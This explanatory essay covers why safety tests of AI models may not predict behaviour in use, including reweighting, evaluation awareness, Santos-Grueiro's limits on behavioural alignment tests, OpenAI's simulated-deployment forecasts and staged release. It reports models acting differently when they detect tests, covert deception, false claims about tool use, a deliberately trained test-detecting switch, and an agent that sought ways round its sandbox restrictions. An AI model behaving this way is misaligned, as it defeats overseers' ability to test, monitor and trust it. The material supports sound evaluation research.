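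The simplest linking assumption is that the two distributions are the same. A weaker assumption is that no input is more than k times as common in use as in the test. The failure rate in use is then at most k times the rate in the test. In the example, k is 81, because inputs with all four fatal features have become 81 times as common and no other inputs have increased by a larger factor. The bound for the new country is therefore 81 × 0.57%, or about 47%, which is correct but doesn't help the developer much.

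### Correcting for a known difference

A tester who knows how the distributions differ can reweight the results, as in importance sampling. Each item's weight is its probability in use divided by its probability in the test, also called the density ratio. In the example, each fatal feature multiplies the weight by 3 if present (0.3/0.1) and by 0.78 if absent (0.7/0.9). An input with none of the four features has a weight of 0.37, and one with all four has a weight of 81.

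This works well with a million test items. About 100 of them fail, each with a weight of 81, so the estimated failure rate in use is 8,100 in a million, or 0.81%. But 95% of tests with 520 items contain no input with all four features. These tests have no failures to weight, so the estimate is zero.

Reweighting can't help with inputs that the test leaves out. Suppose 5% of prompts in use are in Portuguese, the test contains none, and the other 95% follow the test distribution. The bound of 0.57% applies to the other prompts, but the model could fail on every Portuguese one. The bound on the overall failure rate is 0.95 × 0.57% + 5%, or about 5.5%, and adding more English prompts to the test can't bring it below 5%.

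For real prompts, nobody knows either probability in the density ratio, so evaluators commonly estimate the ratio by training a classifier to distinguish test prompts from logged ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives a prompt a 90% chance of coming from the logs, the estimated ratio for that prompt is 0.9/0.1 = 9. If the classifier is almost always right, hardly any test prompts resemble those in use, so the reweighted result depends on very few prompts.

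### How different are tests from use?

Results can change even when researchers carefully try to recreate a test. In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set, ImageNetV2. Those that had done better on the original images generally did better on the new ones too, so the original test was a good guide to the models' ranking but not to their error rates. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to the new images being slightly harder.

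In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues showed that a test may not identify which model will work best in new conditions. They trained the same kind of network several times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The networks did almost equally well on ordinary test data but differed much more on distorted images, or on medical images from a type of camera not used in the training data. They called this underspecification, because the training data and the test don't determine which of many possible networks the developer gets.

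Kaur compared two standard sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. On two measures of similarity, one based on shared words and the other on embeddings, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another (0.18 and 0.19) as to the real queries (0.057 and 0.055).

Any collection of prompts on a single theme would probably show such a gap, so a developer can't use the figures to work out how much failure rates would change. The figures do show that these benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, though the benchmarks were never meant to. Kaur points out that they could still be close to what real attackers send, but checking this would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none that is public. A developer worried about rude replies to ordinary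 users therefore has evidence against the linking assumption, but there is hardly any evidence either way about attacks.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. It creates a distribution shift that a larger test set doesn't remove. If every test prompt looks like a test and the model misbehaves only on prompts that don't, a billion test prompts will reveal no more misbehaviour than 520.

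Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against covert actions. A covert action is deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that in more than 180 test environments unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

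The training also made the models more likely to recognise tests. To see whether this mattered, the researchers edited the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Covert actions became more common when they removed reasoning about being tested, and less common when they added it. Some of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore appear only in tests. On conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, the same training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI cautions that the two reductions aren't directly comparable because it measured them differently.

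Models can become more likely to recognise tests even when developers don't train them on safety tests. In March 2026, OpenAI reported on an earlier stage of o3's training, which was meant only to improve its abilities. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says that some of the later alignment training at least doubled evaluation awareness.

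These figures cover only what a model writes down. In an OpenAI test where a model could falsify a log, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% at the end of capability training to 0.7% in the released model. Written reasoning about how the test might be graded or monitored also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model started behaving well for good reasons or stopped writing its reasoning down.

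Evaluation awareness has also affected tests of more recent models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8% when researchers weakened the activations associated with recognising a test. Apollo Research tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. According to the system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think the tests provided much evidence about its alignment.

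A model does not always behave better when it recognises a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open models. They gave 35 of them harmful requests from HarmBench with different framings, and used another language model to judge the responses. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical hardly changed the average but raised Qwen2 7B's compliance by 30 percentage points.

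The results of Nayan and colleagues support the conclusion that framing can change behaviour in either direction. This is weaker than their claim that compliance under test conditions makes models look safer than they are. Telling a model that a situation is real also differs from putting it in a real situation, because few users would say that.

The same study tested whether models could tell evaluation transcripts from real ones. The score was the probability of ranking a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. When the format of the prompts no longer revealed their purpose, the best score fell to 0.622, and some models that had done well did no better than chance. Those models had probably learned to recognise exam-style formatting rather than tests themselves. The distinction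 matters little to a tester, because a model that refuses more often when a prompt looks like an exam will behave differently in use.

### Can a test distinguish an aligned model from a misaligned one?

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that finite tests of behaviour can't always distinguish a model that is aligned (one that behaves as its developers intend in every situation) from one that isn't. The argument has three premises:

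1. The tester observes behaviour in only a finite set of possible interactions.
2. Models can make their behaviour depend on signals that accompany a test, such as the format of a prompt.
3. Two different models exist that behave identically in all the interactions the test can include, but differently in others.

No result of the test can distinguish these two models. Because both respond in the same way to everything in the test, every possible set of results is equally probable under both. The likelihood ratio is therefore always 1, and the results never change the odds between them.

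The argument is valid, but the third premise contains almost all of the conclusion. Two systems that behave identically throughout a test will both pass or both fail, whether or not they can recognise tests. This applies to bridges as well as language models. The theorem doesn't show how likely it is that a developer's system is the misaligned one of the pair, which is the practical question.

The first premise is also less of an obstacle than it seems. If a tester draws inputs at random from real use, and the model can't distinguish them from other real inputs, the usual confidence bound applies. The test is finite, but it can include any input that occurs in use. The argument is a serious concern when the test leaves out part of real use and the model can distinguish that part from the test. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests provide useful evidence about behaviour under the tested conditions,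 but objects to extending that evidence to all conditions.

A simulation shows how test results can fail to hold in use. A program has to cross a grid without stepping in lava, and in the test there are always guardrails beside the bridge. One version avoids lava whether or not it sees guardrails, while another takes a risky shortcut when there are few of them. In 100,000 test runs, the first version failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In use, where guardrails were present only half the time, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

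To support the second premise, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, to output the label "refuse" when its system prompt signalled a test and "comply" when it signalled real use. The model chose the right label for every new request when given the system prompts used in training. Santos-Grueiro says about 1,500 examples and a standard training method were enough, in reply to the possible objection that ordinary training favours simpler rules and so wouldn't produce such a switch. The result shows that such models are possible, but not that ordinary training tends to produce them, because he trained the model to switch on purpose.

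The switch also depended heavily on the wording of the system prompts. When he reworded them without changing their meaning, the model chose the right label only 15.9% of the time. In two thirds of cases it produced neither label, and in nearly all the others it answered "refuse", even when the prompt signalled real use. A tester who varied the system prompt slightly would have noticed something wrong with this model. A more capable model might recognise tests from many different signs, and rewording would then reveal less.

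Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit of √(2I) on how much the rate of any behaviour can differ between test and use. Here I is the mutual information, measured with natural logarithms, between what the model sees and whether it is in a test. I is zero if the two situations look exactly alike to the model.

For example, suppose test and use are equally likely beforehand, and the only clue lets the model guess which one it is in correctly 60% of the time. I is then 0.02, and √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2, so a behaviour that never occurs in the test could occur in at most 20% of cases in use. To guarantee a difference of at most 1 in 10,000, the test would have to be so realistic that even the best guesser would be right at most 50.005% of the time. Realistic tests can rule out large differences, but hardly ever the small ones that matter for rare catastrophes.

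### Tests built from real conversations

One way to make a test resemble use is to build it from records of use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. The developer draws a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed.
2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
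3. The new model writes the next response.
4. Another language model checks the responses for unwanted behaviour. The share of bad responses is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, the developer measures real conversations in the same way and compares the two rates.

The linking assumption is now that people will send the new model much the same messages as they sent the old one, and the last step tests it. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. This table shows seven of them, per 100,000 responses:

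| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| False claims about the use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Support for extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

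In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast for this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for GPT-5.4. Assuming that nothing would change would have given an error of a factor of three.

The forecasts were most useful when behaviour changed a lot. Over three releases, Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the rate of a kind of disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The forecasts got the direction of the change right in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual test, which consists of prompts that had previously made a model misbehave. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it was no better overall on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance.

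These forecasts also had an advantage that a developer deciding on a release wouldn't have, because the researchers improved their method after GPT-5.4 was released. They had made their first forecasts before the release, but the published figures come from the improved method. They finalized the new forecasts before looking at the results, though they later corrected errors in the comparison figures.

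Most of the largest errors must have come from some difference in how the researchers ran the model, rather than from changes in what users wrote. When they had GPT-5.4 regenerate responses in its own real conversations, the rates still differed from those in use. Without that difference in how the model was run, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for the linking assumption, but the evidence comes from successive versions of one product, and a model with very different abilities might attract different requests.

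Tests built this way are also much harder to recognise as tests. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9% to 100% of those in each of six groups of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. In 26.8% of the conventional tests for scheming, the model wrote that it was being tested. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones.

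Reweighting conventional tests to match real use would not solve the problem. In the same data, the classifier labelled about 95% of real conversations as unlike tests, but at most about 1% of test conversations. Nearly all the weight would therefore fall on a handful of test items, and some tests had no conversations labelled this way.

Simulation is harder for agents, which run programs and change files, because it isn't safe to let an unreleased model act on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the results of such actions, using about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI's employees. A detector compared a real continuation of each task with a simulated one, and at first it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could consult the original record, the code and past results, this rose to 49.5%, close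 to the 50% expected from guessing. If no better detector exists, the reasoning behind Santos-Grueiro's bound implies that behaviour would differ between simulation and real use by at most about one percentage point.

Outside researchers don't have access to a developer's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a partial substitute. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. OpenAI notes that people who volunteered to share their conversations may have avoided sensitive subjects, and that how people use these models has changed since then.

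Tests built from real traffic are still samples, so a simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Old conversations contain only the attacks that people tried on the old model, and attackers will adapt to the new one. OpenAI's study left out business customers, software that calls the models directly, and conversations with attached files, so its forecasts don't cover those uses.

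### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also collect evidence from use by giving a few people access first and watching what the model does. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from that year in which the company gave some employees access to a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI then paused access because the model was behaving in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured.

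The post describes two kinds of failure. The model often kept looking for a way round restrictions in its computing environment, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user. It also took series of steps that each looked acceptable but led to something nobody would have approved. Controls that check one action at a time can miss the second kind, and a test of short tasks gives a model little opportunity to do it. The test therefore differed from use partly in task length, and adding more short tasks would not have corrected that. The post doesn't name the tests that missed these failures or report how often they occurred.

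OpenAI used the incidents to write new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reads the whole record of a task and can pause the task. The company then replayed a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

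This evidence is limited because a replay of known incidents mainly tests whether the safeguards catch those incidents. OpenAI also doesn't say how many tasks the model ran after its return, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the failure rate.

Staged release also needs a linking assumption, because the first users differ from later ones. Employees are unlikely to attack their own company's model, and the public will use it for things that employees never tried. A developer can expand access in small steps, so that each new group resembles the last, and withdraw the model if failures become more common. These precautions won't expose a model that behaves well only when there are signs that someone is monitoring it, or protect against a failure that does irreversible damage the first time it occurs.
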